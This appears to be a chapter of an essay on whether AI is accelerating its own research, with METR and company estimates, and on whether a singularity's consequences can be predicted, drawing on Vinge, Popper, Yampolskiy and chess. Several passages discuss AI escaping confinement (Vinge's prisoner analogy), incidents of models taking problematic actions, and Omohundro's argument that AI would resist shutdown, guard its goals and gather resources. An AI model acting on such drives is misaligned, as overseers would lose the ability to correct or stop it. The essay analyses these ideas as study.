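The models in the previous section start from the moment when AI does all the research on AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have reached that moment. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. AI does already do much of the work at both companies, and people who call this recursive self-improvement may mean any of three things:

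- *Automation*: AI does some of the research that improves AI. Records of finished work would establish this, provided that somebody outside the company checked the quality.
- *Acceleration*: AI makes the research faster than it would otherwise be. The best evidence would be a trial that gave AI tools to some teams, chosen at random, and not to others. Failing that, progress must have sped up, and extra chips, staff or data must not explain it.
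- *Self-sustaining acceleration*: each gain in capability speeds up research enough to bring the next gain sooner, even if the company adds no people or chips. To establish this, researchers would have to measure how strongly each step in the loop responds to the one before.

A company can automate most of its coding and still progress no faster if something else is limiting its progress. Progress can also speed up once and then stay at the new pace.

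### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates its AI research by how independently Claude, its family of models, does the work. Anthropic says Claude "leads" work that reaches a level it calls AL4, where people still supervise. Claude led less than 1% of the research in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings. Rating errors probably do not explain all of such a steep rise, but the 26% figure itself deserves little weight.

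In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence is again self-reported, though more detailed. By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI computation a day, at the prices customers pay. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work, up from less than one hour before June.

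eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends a day on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends a day solving the problem. OpenAI's success rates are more informative, and they generally rose between January and July, although an AI system classified the outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

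It is less clear how good AI is at research judgement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is another self-reported figure, and making a single good decision is easier than carrying out a whole project.

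Kirgis and colleagues independently tested whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and both companies have since trained stronger models. But the judges had worked on the same questions themselves, which makes their review a harder test than an automatic classifier. The result also fits OpenAI's data in that agents can do the engineering a research project requires but still need people to tell them when the answer is not good enough.

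### Whether progress has become faster

AI researchers believe that AI tools have made them much more productive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By autumn, staff who used Anthropic's best unreleased model put their gain at around twelvefold on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

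Such answers are poor evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised a similar survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also noted that its own past research had found such self-assessments badly calibrated (METR, 2026). Counts of output are not much better evidence. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

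Measuring the models that the research produces avoids some of these problems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. The horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the estimates stop being reliable at the point when AI began to contribute most to research.

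The measurements below that ceiling show faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, estimates it at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. But the same analysis predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If so, the faster growth may be a temporary boost from companies spending more on a method they had previously used little, whether or not AI helped. The faster growth also began before useful coding agents existed, which is evidence against AI as the original cause.

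Anthropic has studied the cause more directly, because its safety policy includes a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 the company reported a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than twofold, and in September it still found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the August report, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Someone who read only the public version could not have known that the company was so close to its threshold.

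In November METR published a higher estimate. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing researchers. They tracked the company's models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) gives METR's overall judgement, which is somewhat less precise: about twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The finding covers only well-specified tasks.

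The evidence for a lasting speedup depends heavily on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. When the three unreleased models are included, progress remains faster after the jump. This is better evidence of a lasting change, but it still covers only about a year.

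METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a wave of hiring, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR thinks these do not explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it is much less certain of this figure than of the acceleration itself. Nobody ran the randomised trial that would settle the question.

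If the estimate is right, AI must have sped up research by more than the headline number. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that help with research does not directly give a company more chips or data. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the hardware half continues at its old pace, software progress must become 2.8 times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made software progress about 2.4 times as fast. The gain in research work would have to be even larger, because additional work brings diminishing returns.

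Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing the causes would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that the report came out shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing at a hoped-for $1.4 trillion.

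A company about to sell shares has a reason to welcome news of rapid progress, but Anthropic's own public estimate in August was lower than METR's, which makes it less likely that METR simply repeated what the company wanted to hear. The redactions are a more serious problem, because readers can assess the 1.9 from the published account of the scores but must take the 80% largely on trust.

The two organisations also differ over when Anthropic reached its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which bases this claim on expected future models and the overall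 rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier the company had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Anthropic's two statements are compatible, but the filing is partly a forecast and does not independently confirm METR's measurement.

### Whether the gain can sustain itself

A company whose progress has doubled in speed may go on accelerating or may settle at the higher speed. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors tried to work out which is more likely. Their model has three steps:

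1. *Research effort improves algorithms.* Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort doubles efficiency. This is the returns to research, r, with a value of 1.
2. *Better algorithms make models more capable.* Efficiency has the same effect in the model as extra training compute. Doubling it adds about 4.5 points on the ECI.
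3. *More capable models add to research effort.* Almost no direct evidence shows by how much.

The loop is just strong enough to keep going at a constant rate if the 4.5 points gained in step 2 double the research effort in step 3. If they do more than that, progress accelerates without any extra staff or chips. The condition is

1 × 6.5 × u > 1

where 1 is the returns to research, 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.72, and u is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point. So u must exceed about 0.15, or 15% per point.

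To estimate the actual value roughly, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the time of the earlier model and the self-reported fourfold speed-up by the time of the later one, which works out to about 9% per point. The true value may be well below 9%, because they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high and staff time is only one part of research effort. They conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating on its own, though the feedback loop seemed to be getting stronger.

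The comparison between 9% and 15% is less secure than it looks, even apart from the survey. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary a great deal, and the threshold varies with them. If research effort still triples each year and the 6.5 is correct, the calculation gives:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
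| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates at all four of these rates, though the studies do not all measure the same parts of training. At the tenfold rate, even 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If algorithmic progress did not speed up in proportion, the returns to research have fallen and the threshold has risen.

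The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same model but is more sceptical. He thinks the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. With a threshold of 15%, that would mean the 16 points between the two Claude models had raised total research effort by only about 30% to 60%. This is far below fourfold, but not absurd if engineers overrate their productivity and computing power limits how many ideas they can test. Naam also argues that ideas get harder to find, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. AI could then be contributing a lot even if the trend stays steady.

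In his September essay, Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's findings from November weaken that part of his case. They do not refute his estimate of the loop, because speed doubled while Anthropic kept adding staff and chips, which does not show what would happen if it stopped adding them. Taken literally, the jump in self-reported productivity from sixfold to twelvefold would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But that calculation treats employees' impressions of their own output as a measure of total research effort, which is also the weakest part of the original calculation.

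METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. The faster progress so far has therefore come mainly from people working with AI, and progress could speed up further if AI takes over the work that still needs people.

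Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which a real acceleration could still fall short of an explosion. The first is a growth spurt, in which AI is good at improving only some parts of the training process, and those parts have limited room for improvement. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, perfecting it can only double the speed. Once AI has used up such gains, the remaining parts limit further progress. The second is a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while its broader abilities improve much more slowly. METR tested only well-specified tasks, so its results do not rule this out.

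Full automation of AI research would not settle the question either, because diminishing returns and limited compute could still slow progress. In September 2026, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on an intelligence explosion. It cites some tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Even if that forecast is correct, it covers only how much research AI could do, so the strength of the feedback would still have to be measured.

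Companies hold most of the data needed to tell whether AI is speeding up its own development. No public figures show how much they spend on running AI for research, which the calculation requires. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published the trend in its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text, and called on other companies to do the same. Outsiders could use such figures to follow the pace of progress, but they would also need data on staff, spending and computing power to tell how much of it was due to AI.

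## The claim that the consequences cannot be known in advance

Even a perfect measurement of the feedback loop would show only how capable AI systems were about to become, and how soon. It would not show what they would do or what would happen to people. Many writers on the singularity hold that nobody can know this beforehand, and they may mean any of four things:

- *The details are unknown.* Nobody can say which inventions superintelligent machines would make in their first year, or in what order.
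- *The broad outcome is unknown.* Nobody can say whether people would be alive, free and prosperous ten years later.
- *The outcome is unknowable in principle.* No evidence or reasoning available before the event could tell anyone whether people would be alive, free and prosperous.
- *The question is ill defined.* "The consequences of the singularity" is too vague a phrase to have an answer, so there is nothing to know until somebody makes it more precise.

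These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different support. It is possible to predict an outcome without knowing the details. For example, people can predict that water in a kettle will boil even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in it. An outcome that nobody knows today may also still be knowable. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn what the stars are made of, but about 25 years later physicists identified chemical elements in the Sun from its light. Showing that something is unknowable requires an argument that covers every possible method of inquiry, including those not yet invented.

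### Being sure of the event but not of its effects

Dean Kamen, the inventor of the Segway, has endorsed both of Ray Kurzweil's books on the singularity. He called *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) a tour de force, "imagining the unimaginable". Of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that humanity was on the brink of a new civilization and that the evidence was "indisputable". Praise written to promote a book is weak evidence of a considered view. Taken at face value, the endorsements suggest that Kamen is sure the singularity will happen and finds its effects hard to picture. They do not suggest that he thinks the effects are unknowable, since he credits Kurzweil with having imagined them.

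Kamen was talking about technology in general when he said, in Qualcomm's podcast *Dean Kamen on why the world needs invention now more than ever* (2018), that his one certainty about the future was that "we're going to be wrong at a much more accelerated pace". He proposed training more inventors to solve problems that nobody can yet foresee. In *Interview with Dean Kamen* (Reese, 2018), he said that AI amplifies thinking as a bulldozer amplifies muscle, and that an amplifier helps people do both good and harm. His view is closest to the claim that the details are unknown, because he expects industries that nobody has conceived of yet but thinks the broad outcome depends on how responsibly people use the tools. Vinge would have rejected the word "tools", because he thought a superhuman machine would be no more our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

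A person can be sure that an event will happen without knowing its effects. Expectant parents may know to within a few weeks when their child will be born but have almost no idea what sort of adult the child will become. Similarly, someone could forecast superintelligence from trends in computing, but those trends give little information about what a superintelligence would do.

The ignorance cannot be complete, though. Anyone who is sure that machines will come to drive change already knows one of the main effects, which is that human decisions would count for less. Confidence that the singularity will happen also depends on predictions about people. Vinge argued that no ban could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that if one group were forbidden to make it, another would make it first. If this reasoning about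 competition works until superintelligence arrives, those who say the consequences are unknowable need to explain why it would stop working immediately afterwards.

Some people are sure of both the singularity and its effects. In July 2026, Altman said that we are in the singularity and that it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). If the broad outcome cannot be known in advance, there are no grounds for his forecast or for predictions of disaster.

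### Vinge's argument and the replies to it

The reasoning behind the event horizon thesis in Vinge's 1993 essay comes to two premises and a conclusion:

1. After the singularity, minds more capable than ours will drive events.
2. We cannot predict the choices of minds more capable than ours.
3. We therefore cannot predict events after the singularity.

To support the claim that such minds would be in charge, Vinge argued that nobody could confine them. He compared such a mind to a person locked in a house, with limited access to the outside, by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out.

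He relied mainly on comparisons with animals to support the claim that we could not predict their choices. He distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a mind like ours that runs faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a mind that also differs in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after living as a dog for a thousand years, and expected the reader to answer no. By analogy, people could not reach the insights of a strongly superhuman mind just by thinking longer.

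Weak and strong superhumanity would be hard to predict for different reasons. If a weakly superhuman mind thought a million times as fast as a person, one person would need about 2,700 years to repeat a single day of its thinking. People could reach its conclusions, but far too late. Only a strongly superhuman mind would make choices beyond human thought, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like.

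In 1998 Robin Hanson collected replies to Vinge from several writers, who together disputed every step of his argument. The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that more capable minds would necessarily drive events, noting that Richard Feynman, despite his intelligence, never ran for president. He also compared machines and people to humans and bacteria, which can both make a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly occupy different niches. If superintelligent machines wanted something that people do not compete for, large parts of human life might stay as predictable as they are now.

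The philosopher Max More accepted that superintelligence would matter but expected a "surge" instead of a singularity. Even a very fast thinker has to wait for the results of experiments, and to change the world it needs money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. More was thinking partly of a world with only a few such machines. Software is easy to copy, so there might soon be many, but they would face the same bottlenecks. His reply matters for prediction because slow change gives forecasters time to correct their mistakes. They may be able to predict one year ahead even if they cannot predict ten, and they can update their forecasts each year.

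Hanson disputed Vinge's claim that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He thought the comparison wrongly assumed a single ranking of minds in which no creature can understand one far above it. Goldfish cannot understand us because they cannot think abstractly. People can think abstractly, and they also have language and several sciences of mind, so Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain a new kind of mind to them.

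This is a good reply to the claim that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible, but less effective against the claim that they would be unpredictable. A student can follow a proof that she could never have found. Similarly, people might understand a machine's decision once somebody explained it, even if they could not have predicted it.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if events depend closely on the particular choices these minds make. Some outcomes would be the same whatever they chose. Nielsen gave examples from science. If Einstein's special theory of relativity is right, a signal faster than light could carry messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no machine will ever send one. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts available since the 1920s. Computer scientists have proved that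 some problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. These results limit every future technology, and researchers discovered them without having to foresee any particular machine.

Nielsen conceded that such limits are not the most interesting thing about the future, and he was not sure that anyone could say much about its social, political and economic institutions. The limits exclude some details but leave the broad outcome open, since people could flourish or go extinct without anything exceeding the speed of light.

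Nick Bostrom went further and predicted aspects of the outcome itself. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several such agents competed, he thought forecasters could use economic reasoning to predict parts of their behaviour. He also argued that people would create these minds and could therefore influence their values. A superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, so the future might follow one of a fairly small number of tracks, each ending in the state that best satisfies some set of values. A forecaster would then need to know only which values the first superintelligence was likely to have.

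Bostrom's last argument works only if the makers give the machine the values they intend, and he allowed that a serious mistake could prevent this. Recent evidence makes such a mistake seem more likely than it may have in 1998. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their leading models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Today's models are not superintelligent, and many incidents may be minor. But if developers cannot reliably control what their systems do now, a forecaster cannot assume that later systems will have their makers' values.

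Bostrom also distinguished predicting a future from imagining it. Someone might correctly predict a universe full of intensely happy minds but have no idea what such happiness would feel like. In that sense, posthumans could be as hard for us to imagine as we are for goldfish, but we could still make useful predictions about them.

### What Vinge predicted anyway

Vinge did speculate about what might follow the singularity. His 1993 essay calls human extinction one possibility. In another, human-like minds survive as components of larger systems, with some of these minds so specialized that today's society would put them in a mental hospital. In the best case he could imagine, people become the superhuman minds and can live as long as the universe lasts, while those who prefer not to change are treated kindly.

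He also predicted that superhuman minds would probably be able to communicate at widely varying speeds, including speeds far higher than speech or writing allows. They might also copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought existing ideas of good and evil would then fit badly, because they assume separate, unchanging minds with only weak connections between them. Even so, he expected some notions of ethics to survive.

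In the essay, Vinge also urged researchers to pay more attention to *intelligence amplification*, which means using computers to make people more capable instead of building separate artificial minds. He suggested human-machine teams at chess tournaments, better tools for group decisions and direct connections to the nervous system. He was not sure that this path was safer, since it might create a "rather sinister elite" whose members still had the competitive instincts of evolved animals. He would have had no reason to compare the dangers of the two paths if he had thought the outcome strictly unknowable.

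Vinge's general statements were sometimes much stronger than his forecasts. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, listed in Elon University's predictions database, he said that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Hanson did not think Vinge could mean this, since Vinge also liked to speculate about life after that point. Hanson asked him to drop the image of an opaque wall across the future, and preferred to say that our view fades into a fog of possibilities, as it always does.

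In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) put the claim much more cautiously, saying that what comes after the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". This is close to Hanson's fog, and it allows for forecasts that are worse than usual but better than guesses. In his own forecasts, Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours. He hoped that amplified human intelligence would help researchers keep up with events and keep some control over them.

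### The comparison with a black hole

The name "event horizon thesis" suggests that physics has a precedent for a future nobody can see into. But people sometimes confuse a black hole's horizon with the singularity at its centre, where the equations of general relativity break down. *Telling the Future* notes that Vinge may not have meant the analogy strictly.

Nobody outside a black hole can observe what happens inside its event horizon, but physicists can calculate what happens to an object after it crosses the horizon, and their equations fail only near the centre. People in 2026 cannot observe a world with superintelligence, but they cannot observe next week either, and they still predict it from what they know about the present and about how things change.

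The centre of a black hole, which Vinge used in *Omni* in 1983, is a better comparison. Existing theories break down there, but this shows only that they are incomplete. Physicists hope that a theory combining gravity with quantum mechanics will describe the centre, so most of them treat it as unknown and keep working on it. If our models of economies and minds would fail in the same way after a technological singularity, better models might still work.

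Bostrom remarked in 2026 that someone can cross an event horizon without noticing. A person who falls in can no longer get out, but can still see light arriving from outside and calculate what lies ahead. Applied to AI, the comparison supports the worry that people could permanently lose control while daily life still seemed normal, but not the claim that they could not have foreseen this loss.

The physics of event horizons complicates Bostrom's comparison, because a horizon's exact position depends on whether light will ever escape, which depends partly on what falls in later. Someone who measured their surroundings perfectly therefore still could not tell whether they had crossed the horizon. If the same is true of AI, nobody can show from the state of the world in 2026 alone that people have passed a point of no return.

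The horizon at sea, which moves as a ship sails towards it, may be a better comparison. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's collection, preferred to speak of a *concept horizon*, which also depends on the observer and keeps moving. He thought the future had already become unpredictable for most people, because few had tried to understand how the modern world was changing. On this view, there is no single date after which everything is unpredictable. An engineer and a farmer may differ in how far ahead they can predict, and the same person may be able to predict further ahead in physics than in politics.

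### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper offered an argument of principle that does not depend on superhuman minds. It appears in the preface he added to *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957. By "historicism" he meant the view that the social sciences should aim to predict the course of history, by finding the laws or trends that govern it. His argument, slightly shortened, runs:

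1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about knowledge. Popper reasoned that anyone who could state today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He also claimed to have proved logically that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and he extended this to whole societies of predictors.

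The argument rules out forecasting the content of a discovery before anyone has made it, but it does not rule out knowing that a discovery is likely or what it would make possible. For example, people can know that a perfect malaria vaccine would save many children without knowing its formula. Popper limited his conclusion to historical developments insofar as new knowledge affects them, and he accepted that economists and others could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

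Superintelligence would make the problem worse. If machines made discoveries ten times as fast, a forecaster looking one year ahead would face as much new knowledge as she now faces over ten years. But Popper's argument gives no reason to expect a sharp boundary when superintelligence arrives, since it applies just as well to a forecaster in 1900. It also applies however intelligent the forecaster is, so even a superintelligence could not know its own future discoveries in advance. Popper therefore gives little support to the event horizon thesis, according to which the forecaster fails because she is less intelligent than the minds she wants to predict.

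### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, tried to prove a limit that does depend on this difference in intelligence. His paper "Unpredictability of AI" (2019) argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
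4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The LessWrong version of the argument starts from the assumption that you could *always* predict what a superintelligence would do, and the added "always" makes the argument's scope clearer. Refuting that assumption shows only that you would be wrong at least once, so the proof rules out a perfect record but not a very good one. Someone who was right about each decision 99% of the time would know a great deal, but would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting a thousand independent decisions right in a row, and so would fail Yampolskiy's test almost every time.

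The inference that anyone who can predict a superintelligence's decisions must be equally intelligent also needs a restriction. If a machine announced its decisions in advance and then carried them out, a child could predict them. An engineer could predict them by running a second copy of the machine in the same situation. Neither would become superintelligent by doing so. The proof shows only that an unaided person could not work out every decision of a superintelligence by reasoning alone.

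Yampolskiy's own claim is almost as narrow. He says that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligent system, even if they know its final goals. He accepts that they could still make better-than-chance statistical predictions. This supports the claim that the details are unknown, and in part unknowable, but it does not establish that the broad outcome is unknown. As LessWrong notes, someone who could predict a superintelligence's goals could predict that it would probably achieve them, without knowing how.

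Details can still decide outcomes. If one decision in a thousand settles whether people survive, a forecaster who predicts only the other 999 correctly still doesn't know whether they will. Vinge compared the arrival of the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off but which may be hard to steer with a well-chosen nudge. Whether the consequences can be known therefore depends largely on how sensitive the outcome is to particular choices. Popper and Yampolskiy do not show that it is this sensitive, and the physical limits that Nielsen described do not rule this out.

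### Whether the question has an answer

Some disagreements about the consequences may come from the question itself. According to The Week, when people ask whether humans or AI systems are more intelligent, Riemer and Peter reply that the "question does not compute", because AI's abilities are so uneven. If they are right, Vinge's phrase about minds more capable than ours is unclear. Naming the tasks that matter, such as research, persuasion and military planning, would make it clearer. A machine that surpassed every person at those three could drive events even if it was very bad at something a child can do.

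The claim also depends on what "singularity" means. In 1998, Bostrom asked what we should say if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely rapid, but the future turned out to be predictable. We could say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but the answer affects the argument. If unpredictability is part of the definition, "nobody can predict what follows the singularity" is true by definition, and we learn nothing about superintelligence from it.

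Nielsen suggested that a future is predictable to the extent that we do not assign equal probabilities to the possibilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. The test works well with two candidates, but for the long-term future its result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the options are survival and extinction, equal probabilities give extinction a 50% chance. If survival is split into three versions, extinction's chance falls to 25%. A person who claims to know nothing about the future would have to explain which probability follows from that ignorance.

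A more precise question avoids most of these difficulties. One could ask whether at least a billion people will be alive ten years after AI systems first do all the research on AI. Nobody knows the answer, and reasonable people could give very different probabilities, but they would be disagreeing about the same thing. Even this question might become unclear if people could copy and merge their minds, as Vinge imagined, because it would no longer be obvious how to count them.

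## What can be predicted about a mind more capable than ours

Estimating whether a billion people would still be alive ten years after AI takes over AI research requires some idea of how a superior mind would behave. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2006) imagined that his laboratory built a human-level AI one Friday at noon and left it running until Monday. Running a million times as fast as a human mind, it would have had thousands of years to think, and would be "somewhere unimaginable to us". It might have destroyed humanity or left. Kuipers thought it more likely that the machine would have gone insane from boredom, a prediction that assumes a mind much like ours.

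His list of possibilities is so varied because he assumed nothing about the machine's goals. In chess, everyone knows the players' goals, so the result is much easier to predict.

### Chess and Vingean uncertainty

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, and the difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the lead in points, a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With no lead, the expected score is 0.5. It rises to 0.91 for a lead of 400 points and to 0.99 for a lead of 800, which is roughly the gap between a good club player and the world champion.

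A club player facing a champion can be almost sure that she will lose, even though she cannot predict the champion's moves. Even if she could guess each move correctly half the time, she would have less than one chance in a trillion of guessing forty in a row.

When people face a more capable agent, they become less sure of its particular actions but more sure of the results. Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, calls this combination *Vingean uncertainty*. Its entry accepts the reasoning behind Yampolskiy's proof but rejects the claim that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

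The club player does not predict the result from her predictions of the moves. Suppose she assigns a probability to every move that the chess computer Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she has probably missed something, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

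In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident they will arrive, because his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads.

Some readers of the essay doubted that this had much to do with intelligence. One pointed out that a thermostat keeps a room at a predictable temperature, although nobody can say when the heating will switch on. Another remarked that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. The thermostat is a fair comparison, because it too selects its actions for their result, and it makes this kind of prediction look less mysterious. The pinball is different, because someone who knew how likely the ball was to bounce each way at every bumper could work out that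 it would reach the bottom, whereas knowing how likely Deep Blue was to make each move would not reveal who wins.

### What the chess example assumes

A club player can predict that she will lose to a champion partly because she knows that he wants to win. If a gambler had paid him to lose, his skill would make his defeat more certain, and the same ratings would support the opposite forecast. Capability alone is a reason to expect that a mind will get what it wants, but this is of little use if we don't know what it wants.

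Chess also has fixed rules, so the champion can win only by moving pieces. Outside the game, he could bribe the arbiter or persuade his opponent to resign, and she could not have predicted either from a list of legal moves. Success in chess is clearly defined too, because both players can recognise checkmate. People who agreed that a machine's goal was to make everyone happy could still disagree about whether it had succeeded if everyone took a drug that made them feel happy.

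Finally, the lead D in the Elo formula is calculated from earlier results between people playing the same game. No superintelligence has competed with humanity, so there are no results from which to calculate D.

Arbital mentions an exception at the other extreme. In a very simple, closed domain, people may already know the best play, which makes superhuman play impossible, as in noughts and crosses. The more open the domain, the more room a superior mind has to do something nobody had thought of.

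A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's goal may still be able to predict some of the means it will use. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine whose purpose is obscure. Someone who saw superconducting cables in it could guess that they carried electrical power efficiently, since machines with very different purposes need power.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, because it could not win games while off. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, defend themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

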